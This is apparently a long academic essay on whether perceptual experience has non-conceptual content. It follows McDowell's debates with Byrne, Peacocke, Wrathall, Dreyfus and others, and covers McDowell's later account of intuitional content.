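The third step distinguishes a reason from the report of it. A man who explains that he left his coffee because it tasted bitter uses the concept BITTER, but a baby who spits out the same coffee may have tasted what he tasted. The fourth step answers a better argument that McDowell might give: an experience cannot be someone's reason unless she has the concepts to state it, so non-conceptual experience cannot be a reason. Byrne accepts the premise but not the conclusion. On his view, she needs the concept SQUARE for the experience to be her reason *for judging that something is square*. A toddler could have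 the same experience, but since the toddler cannot judge that things are square, there is no such judgement for the experience to support.

Byrne points out that McDowell's concession fits badly with these arguments. If being able to state a reason made it conceptual, then the reason of someone who had mastered Peacocke's theory would be conceptual too. Yet McDowell allows that her reason would come from an experience with non-conceptual content. His remaining complaint is that ordinary people lack the theory, but they can still say that a tile looks square.

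### Whether McDowell can answer

McDowell could challenge the use of "because". Suppose that a doctor says "he has measles, because he has that rash". The rash is not conceptual, and the doctor can state her reason. But the rash is a reason only in the sense that Ginsborg's wet streets are, as a fact that counts in favour of a belief. The doctor's belief about the rash is what makes her reasonable. If the woman's relation to her own experience is like the doctor's relation to the rash, then Davidson was right, since the woman's belief about how the tile looks is what makes her reasonable.

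McDowell could treat his concession in the same way. Someone who uses a theory of perception to work out what her experience indicates is like the person who studies the dent in the wax tablet. Her experience gives her evidence, but it does not support her belief in the way McDowell thinks an ordinary experience does.

In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck shares part of this worry. If non-conceptual features of experience could affect what people believe only by becoming things people think *about*, the view would come too close to the old theory that we perceive inner objects and infer the outer world from them. But Heck does not think non-conceptual experience has to work like this. A cup's seeming yellow to someone is different from her believing that it seems yellow. Her belief about how the cup seems is not what supports her belief that it is yellow, and Heck thinks this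 does not prevent the seeming itself from being a reason.

Peacocke's account gives the same order. The woman responds to the look of the tile by judging that it is square. She thinks about how it looked only afterwards, if someone asks, and her answer reports a reason she already had. The doctor, by contrast, has to notice the rash and believe that the patient has it before it can affect her diagnosis.

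Like the cyclist, the woman responds to something without thinking about it, but her case differs in two ways. First, the tile's look is conscious, and part of having the concept SQUARE is responding to looks of this kind. Second, she can withhold her response. If someone tells her about a trick mirror, she will stop taking her experience at face value, and the look will no longer entitle her to believe that the tile is square. McDowell thinks this ability to step back makes people responsive to reasons *as* reasons, but he has not shown that people can step back only from conceptual experiences.

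The cyclist may not be as thoughtless as McDowell supposes, either. Debarry describes an example from Adrian Cussins, who used to ride a motorcycle fast through London. A policeman once stopped him and asked if he knew how fast he was going. In one sense Cussins knew, since he had kept adjusting his speed to the state of the road, and he held himself as responsible for these adjustments as for his judgements. But he could not have given the speed in miles per hour. If Cussins is right, skilled movement involves a kind of awareness that a person can get right or wrong. This doesn't directly help Peacocke, because Cussins thinks such awareness is judged by how well the person acts, not by truth. But the example makes it less obvious that a person acts blindly whenever she acts without a reason she could state.

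So the articulability requirement does not establish McDowell's conclusion that a reason, like the response to it, must involve concepts. Byrne claims only this, and does not claim to have proved that non-conceptual experience justifies beliefs. McDowell could still hold that reasons must involve concepts, but he would then be assuming what he set out to prove.

### Experience that is ready for concepts

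Wright concedes more to McDowell. He proposes that an experience could occur without concepts and yet call for a particular concept in anyone who has it. He accepts that the woman uses her concepts passively when she takes her experience as a reason, and disagrees with McDowell only in holding that the experience could have occurred without them. He takes no position on Evans's idea that an experience has content of its own before anyone applies concepts to it.

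Wright offers the proposal partly because of the case of pain. If experience required concepts, a creature without the concept PAIN could not feel what people feel when they are in pain. We do not ordinarily think that pain depends on concepts in this way, and Wright finds McDowell's attempt to soften this result wholly unpersuasive. If experience only has to be fit for concepts, the problem about infants and animals does not arise.

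McDowell insists that the senses' contribution to experience can't be separated, even in thought, from that of concepts. He would probably say that Wright has brought back the Given as raw material for concepts to shape. Wright accepts that experiences as he conceives them would be a kind of Given, but not the mythical kind, because they justify a belief only by means of concepts.

It is less clear that Wright can stay neutral about content. If the woman's experience, before concepts have shaped it, rationally requires her to allow that the tile may be square, something non-conceptual bears on what she should think, and Wright needs to explain how. If the experience merely triggers the concept, its role is causal, and McDowell's objection applies. Peacocke could provide the missing explanation, since he explains which looks go with which concepts and why the resulting judgements are true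 when the looks are accurate. But his account requires the experience to have correctness conditions of its own, so Wright could not adopt it and remain neutral.

### Non-conceptual states and non-conceptual contents

How much of McDowell's argument survives also depends on what "non-conceptual" means. Heck (2000), in *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, argued that McDowell's objections work against some ways of developing Evans's idea but not all. Speaks draws a distinction similar to the one between the state view and the content view. He calls an experience's content *relatively* non-conceptual if it includes something the perceiver does not grasp at the time, and *absolutely* non-conceptual if it differs in kind from the content of beliefs. Neither property trivially entails the other.

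On the state view, the woman's experience and her belief can have the same content, so McDowell cannot object that the experience is unfit to support the belief. In *Mind and World*, he argues that what a person takes in through experience, that things are thus and so, is also something she can judge, and is therefore conceptual. Byrne replies that sameness of content does not settle whether having the experience requires having the concepts. McDowell therefore has to rely on the articulability requirement to oppose the state view.

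One piece of evidence for the state view involves a person who uses an old experience as a reason. Speaks discusses Michael Martin's case of a girl, Mary, who plays a game with an eight-sided and a twelve-sided die. She treats all dice with more than six sides alike and does not have the concept of a dodecahedron. Years later she acquires the concept, remembers the game, and realises that one of the dice was a dodecahedron. Martin concludes that her experience had represented the die's shape all along.

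Speaks objects that people can infer things from a remembered experience that were never part of its content. He remembers seeing "Ad majorem dei gloriam" on a plaque at his school before he knew any Latin. Once he had learned some, he could work out that the plaque said "For the greater glory of God", although he had not seen this at the time. The example shows that Martin's principle is too general, but Mary's case seems different. The plaque would have looked the same to Speaks if the words had meant something else, whereas an eight-sided die would have looked different to Mary, if she was paying attention. If she now knows the shape from how the die looked, her old experience seems to give her a reason for a judgement that she could not have made then. A conceptualist can answer that she saw the die through simpler concepts, such as face and edge, and worked out the rest.

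The content view faces McDowell's argument more directly, because its defenders have to explain how contents of one kind can support contents of another. Heck approaches this through the mental maps people use to get around. A person's map of Boston represents where things are, but it is not a set of beliefs. She may know how to get somewhere but be unable to give directions unless she imagines walking there. The map does not divide into separate statements, so no single description matches it. Unlike a belief, it cannot represent the negation of what it represents, or that either her map or her husband's is right.

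Yet people revise these maps in sensible ways. If someone arrives at a corner where her map has a bakery and finds a bank, she will put the bank there and move the bakery or leave it out. The change also alters the bakery's spatial relations to everything around it at once. Heck sees no reason to deny that such a change is rational. On this view, visual experience is more like a map than a list of sentences, so its content is non-conceptual too.

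McDowell could say that revising a map is like the cyclist's movements, in that it accords with reason although the person has no reason for it. But people often revise their maps deliberately, after wondering whether they have taken a wrong turning. So the example makes it plausible that thinking can respond rationally to contents that do not have the form of sentences. How a map supports a particular *belief* is a further question, and Peacocke's link between correct experiences and true judgements is still the most definite answer.

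Some arguments for non-conceptual content switch between two readings of "non-conceptual" without making the switch explicit. Peacocke has argued that if animals have no concepts, and some of their perceptions have contents in common with ours, then some of our perceptual content is non-conceptual. Speaks replies that the argument fails on either reading. If "non-conceptual" means that the perceiver lacks the concepts for the content, then animals' perceptions have non-conceptual content, but people might have the concepts for the contents they share with animals. If it means a different kind of content, then animals' lack of concepts does not show that their perceptions have content of that kind.

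In his 2001 paper, Peacocke offers a deeper reason for thinking that the contents differ. Consider a creature that can tell whether three objects are in a straight line only by looking, remembering and moving around them. A child with the concept of a straight line can also lay a ruler along the objects, and she would accept other tests that nobody has thought of yet. She understands that the objects can be in a straight line whether or not she can see that they are. Peacocke thinks that conceptual content brings with it this grasp of an objective world, and that perception alone does not. He agrees with McDowell on this point, but he concludes that people share the simpler kind of content with animals, whereas McDowell thinks that having concepts changes perception throughout.

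Other philosophers share Bermúdez's doubt that the state view can stand by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Josefa Toribio argues that a description of what a creature's state represents should be faithful to how the creature apprehends the world, so if the creature uses no concepts, we should not describe its state with contents made of concepts. *Yes, We Can* reaches the same conclusion from considerations about justification. Mary Jane believes that Spiderman is a superhero, but because she does not know that her neighbour Peter Parker is Spiderman, this gives her no reason to think that her neighbour is one. Descriptions of what she believes must keep the two thoughts apart, or they would credit her with a justification she lacks. If experience does not draw on concepts, its content need not follow such distinctions. It should follow how things strike her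 from where she stands, leaving out, for instance, whatever is hidden from view.

If this is right, the state view alone is not enough to answer McDowell, and one also has to explain how different kinds of content can be rationally related. Byrne's reply to the articulability requirement would still work, because it does not depend on the two contents being the same.

### Hanna's essentially non-conceptual content

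Robert Hanna thinks the state view is hopeless for a different reason, which Bowman (2011) explains in *A Conceptualist Reply to Hanna's Kantian Non-Conceptualism*. If a woman sees a shade for which she has no concept, but somebody else could have one, the content of her experience is non-conceptual only relative to her, and is in itself something a person can think. Hanna therefore looks for content that *no* concepts could determine, and finds it in the way perception is organised in space and time.

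Hanna draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that space differs in structure from concepts. The concept of a tile applies to many separate things, each of which exists whether or not it falls under the concept. Regions of space, however, are parts of a single whole, and people can mark them off only within it. Hanna thinks that perception inherits this structure. A perceiver sees things in directions, such as in front of her or to her left, that depend on where her own body is. Another person can share this content only by being in a position to perceive the same thing. This content serves to let her find and follow things around her, which many animals can also do.

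In one of Hanna's arguments, a speaker explains a point of logic while circling one hand clockwise and the other anticlockwise. His listener concentrates on the logic and follows it, but she also sees clearly what his hands are doing. Since she is using her concepts to follow the logic, Hanna concludes that she sees the movements through non-conceptual abilities. A conceptualist will not accept that following the logic occupies all her concepts. McDowell holds that concepts operate in perception without effort or decision, so she could use some to follow the logic while others operated passively in what she saw.

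The point about directions is harder to dismiss. A listener may not be able to tell from a general description, however long, which way a hand is turning unless the description includes something like "clockwise from here". Conceptualists can reply that *this way round* is itself a concept, which depends on the thinker's position much as *that shade* depends on the sample. Hanna denies that such concepts explain why the experience has the content it has, though he does not deny that people can form them.

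Bowman thinks Hanna's version of non-conceptualism is the strongest, so the case for the view depends on it. But he argues that Kant does not support it. Hanna cites Kant's remark that objects can appear to us without any necessary relation to the understanding, the faculty of concepts. Bowman replies that Kant is there setting out a difficulty that he goes on to solve. Kant uses the subjunctive to describe how things would be if appearances did not fit our concepts. Elsewhere Kant says that intuition, his word for what the senses give us, can come before all thought, but he adds in the next sentence that everything in it has a necessary relation to the "I think".

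One of Bowman's objections matters beyond the interpretation of Kant. Hanna accepts that there may be "rogue objects", which people could perceive although Kant's most basic concepts, such as cause and effect, did not apply to them. Bowman thinks that this gives up Kant's guarantee that people can make sense of whatever they experience. Perceiving a thing would then not ensure that the perceiver could form any rational belief about it. Hanna can answer that such objects would be exceptions, and that perception of ordinary tiles still supports judgements about them. But he then needs something like Peacocke's account to explain how it does. Hanna has more to explain than Peacocke, because the content he describes is wholly independent of concepts and serves primarily to guide a perceiver's movements among the things around her.

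## Merleau-Ponty and Wrathall: a link that is neither cause nor reason

Wrathall accepts more of McDowell's argument than Peacocke or Byrne does. He agrees that one thing can justify another only if both have conceptual content, so non-conceptual experience cannot justify a belief. But he thinks it can still *ground* a belief, and not merely cause it, through what Merleau-Ponty called motivation.

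Merleau-Ponty belonged to the phenomenological tradition, which tries to describe experience as people live through it. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), he objected that other approaches to perception allow only reasons and causes. He described a third link, motivation, in which one phenomenon releases another "by the meaning which it holds out". One of his examples is a man who sets out on a journey because a friend has died. The death moves him because of what it means to him, not by physical force as a strong wind would.

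Wrathall believes that Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty were right to describe most everyday perception as non-conceptual, but he does not defend that description in his paper. He tries to show only that if they were right, everyday perception can still ground people's thoughts. This conditional claim is enough to put him in conflict with McDowell.

### Using a thing and saying what it is

Suppose a woman walks into a lecture hall while talking to a friend. She turns the doorknob, squeezes past some seats and sits down, still thinking about the conversation. Heidegger said that in such a case we do not apprehend the seats or the doorknob, but that they are still there for us, since we steer around them and sometimes stumble against them. Wrathall, following him, calls this natural perception. The woman's activity organises what she perceives, so that the knob is there for turning and the seat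 for sitting on.

If the knob wobbles, she may stop, look at it and remark that it is loose. Heidegger thought that her experience then changes. While opening the door, she treated the knob *as* something to turn, simply by turning it. He called this the hermeneutic "as", from the Greek for interpreting. When she says that the knob is loose, she picks out an object and asserts something about it, which he called the apophantic "as", from the Greek for assertion. On Wrathall's reading, a person can treat something as a thing to turn without yet taking it as anything that could figure in a thought or that she could put into words.

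Wrathall's argument requires the woman to be dealing with the same knob in both cases. If natural perception were of things that no concept could pick out, he says, nobody could explain how it informs thoughts about them. So it must be possible to describe what she perceives in concepts, but it does not follow that concepts already organise it, just as a coastline can be drawn on a map without being made of lines. Wrathall applies this distinction to McDowell's reply about paint chips. He is inclined to accept the reply, but he takes it to show only that a person can describe her experience by saying "that shade", not that the concept was at work in it.

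Once the woman sees *that the knob is loose*, it is easy to understand how her experience can bear on her beliefs. But as Wrathall admits, he still has to explain how the perception she had while turning the knob is related to the one she had when she stopped to look.

### The gleam in the eye and the distant poplar

According to Wrathall, an experience grounds a thought *rationally* if the person can use the experience in inference or justification. It grounds a thought *non-rationally* if some feature of the experience disposes her to have the thought, but she cannot use that feature in either way.

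His first example is Merleau-Ponty's observation that painters took centuries to notice the small reflection of light on the human eye. Early masters left it out of their portraits, and the eyes look dull and sightless. But they presumably saw living faces just as other people do, and the reflection contributed to how those faces looked to them. Since they worked hard at painting what they saw and still left the reflection out, Wrathall concludes that it was not available to their thinking, so they could not have inferred from it that they were facing a live person. It still disposed them to see a live person rather than a mannequin.

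Gabaret, reviewing a later book on motivation, draws the more modest conclusion that people can register information without attending to it. And the gleam was only part of what the painters saw. If asked why he thought his sitter was alive, a painter could have said "look at his eyes". His reason would have been that the eyes looked alive, although he could not have said what made them look that way. McDowell could accept all of this. He would say that the look of the eyes is conceptual and justifies the painter's belief, and that the unnoticed gleam only helps to explain how the painter came to have this experience.

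The other example is harder for McDowell. A drawing shows a man on a road and a poplar that is smaller than the man. The viewer sees a full-sized tree a long way off. If someone asks why she places it so far away, she might say that trees are bigger than men. But this assumes that she already sees the small marks as a tree, and according to Merleau-Ponty they become a tree only by retreating towards the horizon. Wrathall adds that everything the viewer sees in the picture results from arranging it in depth, so nothing she sees could be her basis for the arrangement. Paying closer attention would not help her find a basis, although it would in the example of the gleam.

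Wrathall thinks the viewer sees the poplar as distant because this gives her the best practical grip on the scene. People live among things at different distances, and their bodies are ready to find things arranged that way, even on a flat sheet of paper. He generalises from this to all conceptual perception. Seeing that anything is the case depends on familiarity with the world and how to act in it. Reasoning depends on this familiarity too, so people cannot usually cite it as a reason.

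The circularity in the example does not quite prove that reasons are absent. Someone deciphering bad handwriting may use the sentence to work out a word and the words to work out the sentence. She has reasons for her reading, because the parts support one another. But she has to puzzle it out, whereas the viewer of the drawing just sees a tree, so Wrathall's description of the viewer is the more natural one.

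In both examples, though, what is motivated is a perception. The gleam leads someone to *see* a live person, and the body's readiness for depth leads someone to *see* a distant tree. McDowell's argument was about the next step, from experience to belief. Wrathall thinks motivation covers this step too, but his examples don't show that it does.

### Whether motivation is just a kind of cause

Wrathall says that an experience *disposes* people to have thoughts rather than causes them to. The word "disposes" does little to show that the link isn't causal. A wine glass is disposed to break, and if someone drops it, its fragility helps to cause the breakage. Dispositions can fail to have their usual results, as when people feel drawn to an illusion without believing it, but so can causes, as when a magnet pulls on a nail that someone is holding down.

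Wrathall anticipates the objection that the viewer's bodily readiness simply causes her to place the poplar where she does. He answers that readiness and world fit together in a way that causes and beliefs do not. He contrasts his view with Davidson's, on which an interpreter can match beliefs with causes in more than one way. When a woman opens her hand to grasp a doorknob, her hand is ready for that knob, as part of her leaving that room, and responds to it as something to turn. We could not just as well say that her hand was ready for the light reflected from the brass or for a chain of nerve impulses. So if her dealings with the knob give rise to a thought, Wrathall concludes, we can see that the thought is about the knob.

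This answer combines two points. One is that a readiness is selective, since only certain situations bring it out. But many ordinary causes are selective too. A lock opens only for the right key, and nobody thinks the key's relation to the lock is non-causal.

Wrathall also argues that the readiness responds to what things *mean* to the person. A white dot on a dark disc makes a portrait look alive because the viewer sees it as a gleam in an eye, while a similar dot on a domino has no such effect. This distinguishes motivation from the way one billiard ball moves another, but not from causation in general. Meanings can play a part in causing things, as when an insult makes a man blush.

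Wrathall can accept that motives are causes, since he concludes only that motivation is not *merely* a causal influence. But then he has to say what motivation adds to causation. It must add more than a response to meaning, because the man's blush responds to the meaning of the insult without being a conclusion that he is right or wrong to draw. McDowell complained that Davidson began with beliefs that already had content. One could similarly object that Wrathall begins with a readiness that is already *for* the doorknob, when we wanted to understand how anything in a person's mind comes to be about a doorknob. Wrathall might reply that he means to describe this relation, not to explain it in terms of things that have no meaning.

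### Room for error

An experience that can ground a belief must also be able to mislead. Wrathall writes that a readiness will only respond to particular situations and only uncover particular features of the world. He cannot mean this strictly, since he agrees that bodily readiness often pulls people towards beliefs they know are false. Taken strictly, the claim would leave no room for mistakes, which was also the trouble with the simplest causal theories of content. A museum visitor can respond to a wax figure as she would to a living man, and if her readiness were for whatever triggered it, she would not be mistaken.

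He can use the idea of a practical grip to describe the mistake. As the visitor walks up to the figure, she is ready for it to blink or turn its head. When it does neither, her hold on the scene loosens, and she then sees a wax figure. Merleau-Ponty described someone who sees a tree on a beach and then sees that it is part of a shipwreck. In each case the later way of seeing is better by a standard that applies before anyone makes a judgement.

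It is less clear that this is the standard that belief requires. Gabaret asks whether we can ever learn anything about seeing *truly* from "seeing well", if that means seeing well enough to cope with a situation. The poplar drawing makes this question harder to avoid, because the best grip on it puts the tree far behind the man, though both are on the same flat sheet. The viewer isn't fooled, but only because she knows it is a drawing.

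In daily life the two standards mostly agree, since someone who misjudges the height of a step will trip on it. So beliefs that come from a good practical grip will usually be true. This makes them good beliefs to have, but Burge can explain why by appealing to the reliability of perception, without mentioning motivation.

### Whether motivation justifies

The abstract of Wrathall's paper says that phenomenologists have to explain how perception can give thought "justificatory support", and presents motivation as their answer. But the text of the paper says that the relation between non-conceptual experience and thought *cannot* be justificatory.

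The two statements are compatible if motivation comes before justification. When the doorknob wobbles in the woman's hand, the wobble motivates her to look and see that the knob is loose. This second perception is conceptual, so it can justify her belief that the knob is loose. Perception then supports thought, though its non-conceptual part gives her no reason. On this reading, Wrathall agrees with McDowell about what justifies beliefs and adds an account of where conceptual experience comes from. McDowell already allows that non-conceptual states may cause experiences. Wrathall goes further by treating those states as part of conscious experience.

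Alternatively, motivation might support a belief directly without justifying it. Wrathall's definition does not guarantee this. Suppose a woman distrusts a new neighbour because of the slant of his eyebrows, which she has never noticed. The slant affects how his face looks to her and disposes her to think he is dishonest, but she cannot use it as a premise. It therefore meets the definition of a non-rational ground. Yet her belief is hardly better founded than the belief of the man who thinks there is a wasp because a hypnotist told him so. Wrathall needs a further condition to distinguish the case of the gleam from the case of the eyebrows.

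In *Motivation and the Primacy of Perception*, Antich (2021) tries to provide one, arguing that motivation is a distinct way of grounding knowledge. According to Gabaret, he thinks that a true judgement counts as knowledge if it is "normatively motivated", meaning that the perceiver has responded to the scene as the norms of perception require. These norms include resolving what is unclear and getting a good grasp of the object. When two motives conflict, one is right, and the perceiver should follow it. She does not also need an explicit justification.

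Antich also uses an idea from Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology. If someone thinks with her eyes shut that a tile is square, her thought is empty. When she looks at the tile, what she sees *fulfils* the thought. This does help with the eyebrows example, because seeing a square tile fulfils the thought that it is square, whereas seeing a man's eyebrows does not fulfil the thought that he is dishonest.

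Gabaret reports that Antich objects to each of the main rivals. Davidson, Antich says, cannot explain why some descriptions of a scene are right and others wrong. This is unfair, since Davidson thinks that a perceptual belief is simply true or false, but on his view the perceiver's experience does not make a description right. Against McDowell, Antich says that people are not free to revise how things look to them, or how those looks incline them to judge. McDowell can agree, since he asks only that people be able to step back and consider whether to accept what their experience presents.

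The larger difficulty is to explain why a motive that makes it *right* to judge something isn't a reason. Gabaret suggests that motives might be implicit reasons, rules that people have absorbed so well that they no longer notice following them. A tennis player who moves into position without thinking may once have had a coach who told her where to stand. Antich replies that some motives are too formless to make explicit. Gabaret answers that such cases are rare and are not the ones Antich mostly discusses. The man who sets out after his friend's death, for example, could easily tell us his reason for going.

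Wrathall uses the word "reason" only for things that people can use as premises. Peacocke does not, so he can count the non-conceptual look of a tile as a reason to judge that it is square. Antich's motives play nearly the same role, so in the case of the tile he and Peacocke seem to disagree mainly about whether to call the look a reason. Wrathall's notion of motivation is weaker, because by his definition a motivated thought need not be right. This makes motivation easier to distinguish from a reason, but also makes it harder to see why someone who thinks as her experience disposes her to is any better off than someone whose experience has merely caused a belief.

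### Dreyfus and McDowell on skilled action

Wrathall's conditional matters only if everyday perception is non-conceptual. Hubert Dreyfus defended this claim against McDowell in a long exchange. *Overcoming the myth of the mental* (Dreyfus, 2006) accused McDowell of accepting a myth of his own, that rational thought pervades everything people experience and do. It called on philosophers to show "how our conceptual capacities grow out of our nonconceptual ones". Temple reports that McDowell rejected the challenge and thought that anyone gripped by it had misunderstood *Mind and World*.

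Dreyfus had at first assumed that concepts are always general, and that McDowell thought of the mind as standing back from what the body is doing. McDowell replied that a concept can be specific to a situation, and that he opposed the picture of a detached mind. Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, accepted both corrections. A carpenter who finds a hammer too heavy for the job is using a situation-specific concept of the kind McDowell meant. But Dreyfus thought that when the work is going well, the carpenter does not notice the hammer as too heavy, or as anything else. Similarly, he said, people absorbed in leaving a room do not see the doorknob as a doorknob, even implicitly.

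Dreyfus distinguished affordances, which are what things allow people to do, from solicitations, which draw people to do it. A door affords leaving whether or not anyone wants to, but it solicits only someone on her way out. A solicitation is much like one of Merleau-Ponty's motives. Dreyfus did not count the response to it as a reflex, because the response can succeed or fail and the person can break it off. But he denied that she responds for a reason, or even that she experiences herself as doing it. A chess grandmaster once said that under extreme time pressure his arm sometimes made a move before he could take in the position.

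McDowell thought that the capacity for concepts is operative even at such moments, and that the answer to "Who is acting?" is always "I am". Dreyfus objected that having a capacity is different from using it. This is a good objection to anyone who argues that people must always be using concepts because they can, since a person who can speak French isn't always speaking it.

McDowell's other evidence is that people can say what they were doing. He and Dreyfus argued about Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who became unable to make routine throws. Dreyfus's explanation was that Knoblauch had started to think about his throwing. McDowell said that even in his good years Knoblauch knew he was throwing to first base to get a runner out. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a collection of essays on the exchange, calls such answers banal because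 they do not explain why a player threw just when and as he did. Experts can also be wrong about what guides them. Many cricket batsmen have a strong experience of keeping their eye on the ball, but experiments have shown that they don't.

These banal answers are more useful to McDowell than the reviewer suggests. If someone asks the woman why she believes that the tile is square, McDowell needs her only to be able to say that she saw it, not to know which details of the light and the edges made it look that way. People may well respond to many details that they could never put into words, as the painters responded to the gleam, and still be able to think about the resulting experience and give it as a reason.

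Dreyfus's picture of expertise is also open to question. Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, challenges it in the same collection. She describes dancers deliberating about how to respond to the music and whispering instructions to themselves as they move, and she thinks performances on autopilot are dull. The reviewer adds that the debate has had little contact with research on skill. The woman who opens a door while chatting is a better example for Dreyfus than the expert, because nobody thinks she is deliberating about the doorknob.

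Even if Dreyfus was right, his description of absorbed activity may not be the one Wrathall needs. In his contribution to the collection, Dreyfus wrote that people absorbed in an activity merge into a field of attractive and repulsive forces. Joseph Schear, the editor, argues that nobody could grasp such a field in thought, even afterwards, because it contains no distinct objects that a person could keep track of and recognise again. But Wrathall said that what people perceive can ground their thoughts only if they can describe it in concepts. On Wrathall's reading of Heidegger, the woman at the door treats the knob as something to turn. Dreyfus denied that she experiences the knob as anything. Heidegger did say that people always deal with things *as* things, but Dreyfus took this as a claim about human understanding, not about how the experience feels.

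A passage from Jean-Paul Sartre, which Dreyfus quoted, suits Wrathall better. Sartre says that when he runs after a streetcar he is not aware of any "I", and the world is full of things that attract and repel him. As the reviewer points out, the streetcar is still there in his experience for him to think about, so it is easy to understand how the experience could lead to the thought that the streetcar is leaving. But McDowell can also accept Sartre's description, and ask how the runner could see a streetcar in a way that lets him think about it unless his concepts were already involved in seeing it.

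## McDowell's revised account: conceptual content without propositions

McDowell changed his answer to that question during the exchange with Dreyfus. In *Mind and World*, the runner would take in *that* the streetcar is leaving, which he can also judge. But in a 2007 reply to Dreyfus, McDowell wrote that a perceiver may have to carve out an aspect of what she sees before she can think about it by itself. He set out the new view in *Avoiding the Myth of the Given* (2008), where he still holds that human experience is conceptual throughout but gives up two assumptions about what this involves.

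### Seeing a cardinal

Suppose a birdwatcher sees a cardinal and knows at once, without inference, what it is. McDowell used to assume that an experience must contain everything it lets a person know without inference, so her experience would have to contain the concept CARDINAL. But a friend who has never heard of cardinals may see the bird in just the same way, and his experience cannot contain a concept he lacks. McDowell now says that the birdwatcher's experience only makes the bird visible to her, and that she knows it is a cardinal because she can recognise cardinals.

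The same reasoning excludes the concept BIRD from the content of the birdwatcher's experience. McDowell thinks it natural to limit that content to colours, which only sight detects, and shape, size, position and movement, which other senses can detect too. He suggests that she also sees an animal, but that "animal" describes how the rest of the content is unified rather than adding another concept to it. She sees something perch or hop, which nobody could see a stone do.

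Kalpokas (2019), in *Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience*, doubts that the two friends have the same experience. The duck-rabbit drawing can look like a duck or like a rabbit. Someone who can't see it switch might still be inclined to say, correctly, that it shows both animals. This person must therefore lack something in the experience, rather than an inclination to judge. Kalpokas thinks that a cardinal likewise looks different to people who know about cardinals, as a sentence sounds different to people who understand the language. McDowell can agree that there is a difference without putting CARDINAL into the experience. The birdwatcher may notice a crest and a black mask that her friend overlooks, and these are matters of shape and colour. Even the duck and the rabbit face different ways. The sentence is harder for McDowell to explain like this, unless knowing a language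 changes only how people hear the sounds.

McDowell also used to assume that experience has propositional content. When the birdwatcher judges that the bird is red, she puts concepts together. McDowell now thinks that she puts nothing together when she simply sees the bird. She sees a red, crested, perching thing all at once, and has to single out its colour before she can say anything about it. He uses Kant's term and calls this *intuitional* content. He still counts it as conceptual, because the capacity that unifies a judgement also unifies what she sees, and because every aspect of it is ready for use in a judgement. She may have no word for the angle of the bird's crest, for example, but she can attend to it and think about "that angle".

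### Travis's criticism

McDowell made these changes partly in response to the philosopher Charles Travis, who argued in "The Silence of the Senses" (2004) that experience does not represent anything as being so. If it did, something would have to settle how it represented things. Looks cannot settle this, because whatever looks like a cardinal also looks like a good model of a cardinal. If the bird on the branch turns out to be a model, the birdwatcher's experience was not false. She saw a thing with a certain look and mistook it for a real cardinal. Travis holds that experience brings people's surroundings into view, and that only the people represent them as being one way or another.

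McDowell now accepts much of this. He agrees that seeing the bird leaves open what, if anything, the birdwatcher takes to be so. He also concedes something to Davidson, who had asked what it could mean to "take in" a fact without believing it. McDowell now thinks that if experience had propositional content, it would be hard to deny that having an experience is already taking things to be so. Since a bird is not something one can believe or disbelieve, an experience that presents just the bird is clearly not a belief.

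Unlike Travis, McDowell still holds that experience has content. He thinks people can get knowledge from what they see only if the rational capacities they use in judging are also at work in seeing. Otherwise a person would be given something to know without having the capacities needed to know it, which is how he now describes the Myth of the Given.

### A reason that is not a premise

On McDowell's earlier account, experience and judgement could share a content, so it was easy to see how one supported the other. On the new account, the birdwatcher's entitlement to judge comes from "the presence to one of the object itself", not from a premise supplied by her experience. Similarly, a customs officer who opens a suitcase to check for cigarettes settles the matter without using the suitcase as a premise. McDowell thinks that when all goes well, the bird's actual colour is present to the birdwatcher.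 She could not see it in this way unless the bird were red, so her experience guarantees that the judgement "that is red" is true, though the experience does not logically imply anything.

Davidson would say the officer is reasonable because of what he *believes* once he has looked. In Ginsborg's terms, the contents of the suitcase provide the fact-reason and his belief is the state-reason. McDowell needs more than that. Gersel and Jensen read him as holding that experience itself is the reason and does not merely deliver one.

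Kalpokas thinks the old account did this better. If someone sees *that* her neighbour's car is parked outside, she can conclude that he is at home. If she sees only the car, she needs something else to arrive at a proposition. She might start from the fact that she is seeing the car, but then her premise would be her knowledge of this fact, not the experience. McDowell has since written that he does not think reasons must be propositional, but as Kalpokas complains, he gives no clue how they could be anything else.

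McDowell's best answer is that the perceiver needs no further step from seeing red to judging that something is red, because the same concept is at work in both. But this answer assumes that seeing red involves the concept, so it cannot also be an argument for that claim. And if content that is not propositional can give a reason, it is harder to object to Peacocke, who also says that a look without propositional content can make a judgement rational. Kalpokas mentions Tim Crane's related point that many non-conceptualists could accept McDowell's new picture, adding only that the perceiver first uses concepts when she carves something out.

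### Whether experience still reaches the facts

McDowell used to explain how experience connects belief with truth by saying that a true thought is the same thing as a fact, and that people take in facts when they see. Echeverri (2009), in *McDowell's Conceptualist Therapy for Skepticism*, argues that the new account breaks this connection. Strictly speaking, nobody can see *that* the bird is red any more, because people take in facts only when they judge. And if experience contains only colours, shapes and the like, then ordinary judgements such as "that's a bird" or "that's my cat" always add something to it. This won't reassure a sceptic who worries that such judgements may be mistaken.

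Echeverri even says that in a sense all perceptual judgements are wrong, because they all go beyond what the perceiver sees. This does not follow, since a portrait's caption also goes beyond what the picture shows when it names the sitter, and the name may well be right. For colours and shapes, McDowell still closely ties what a person sees to how things are, since he holds that a person sees the bird's redness only if the bird is red. Echeverri does find one advantage in the new account. When McDowell took facts to be the contents of experience, illusions seemed to require a strange second kind of fact, one that does not obtain. If people see things and not facts, he no longer needs this second kind.

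The objection is stronger for concepts that McDowell no longer includes in the content of experience. The birdwatcher sees a crested red thing on a branch. Something has to justify her judgement that it is a cardinal rather than another bird with the same colours.

### Two ways to check a judgement

Gersel, Thybo Jensen and Thaning (2017), in *McDowell's New Conceptualism and the Difference between Chickens, Colours and Cardinals*, think this problem undoes McDowell's original argument. On the account in *Mind and World*, a person examines her reasons by comparing what she judges with what she experiences and asking whether the judgement follows from the experience. Gersel and colleagues call this the Comparison Model. It explains why McDowell thought experience must be conceptual, since she can compare the two contents in thought only if both are available to thought.

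The birdwatcher cannot check her judgement in this way. "That is a cardinal" does not follow from "that is a perching thing with this shape and these colours". It would follow if she added that only cardinals look like this in North America. But then she would be inferring the bird's species from what she knows about the region's birds, and McDowell insists that she does not infer it.

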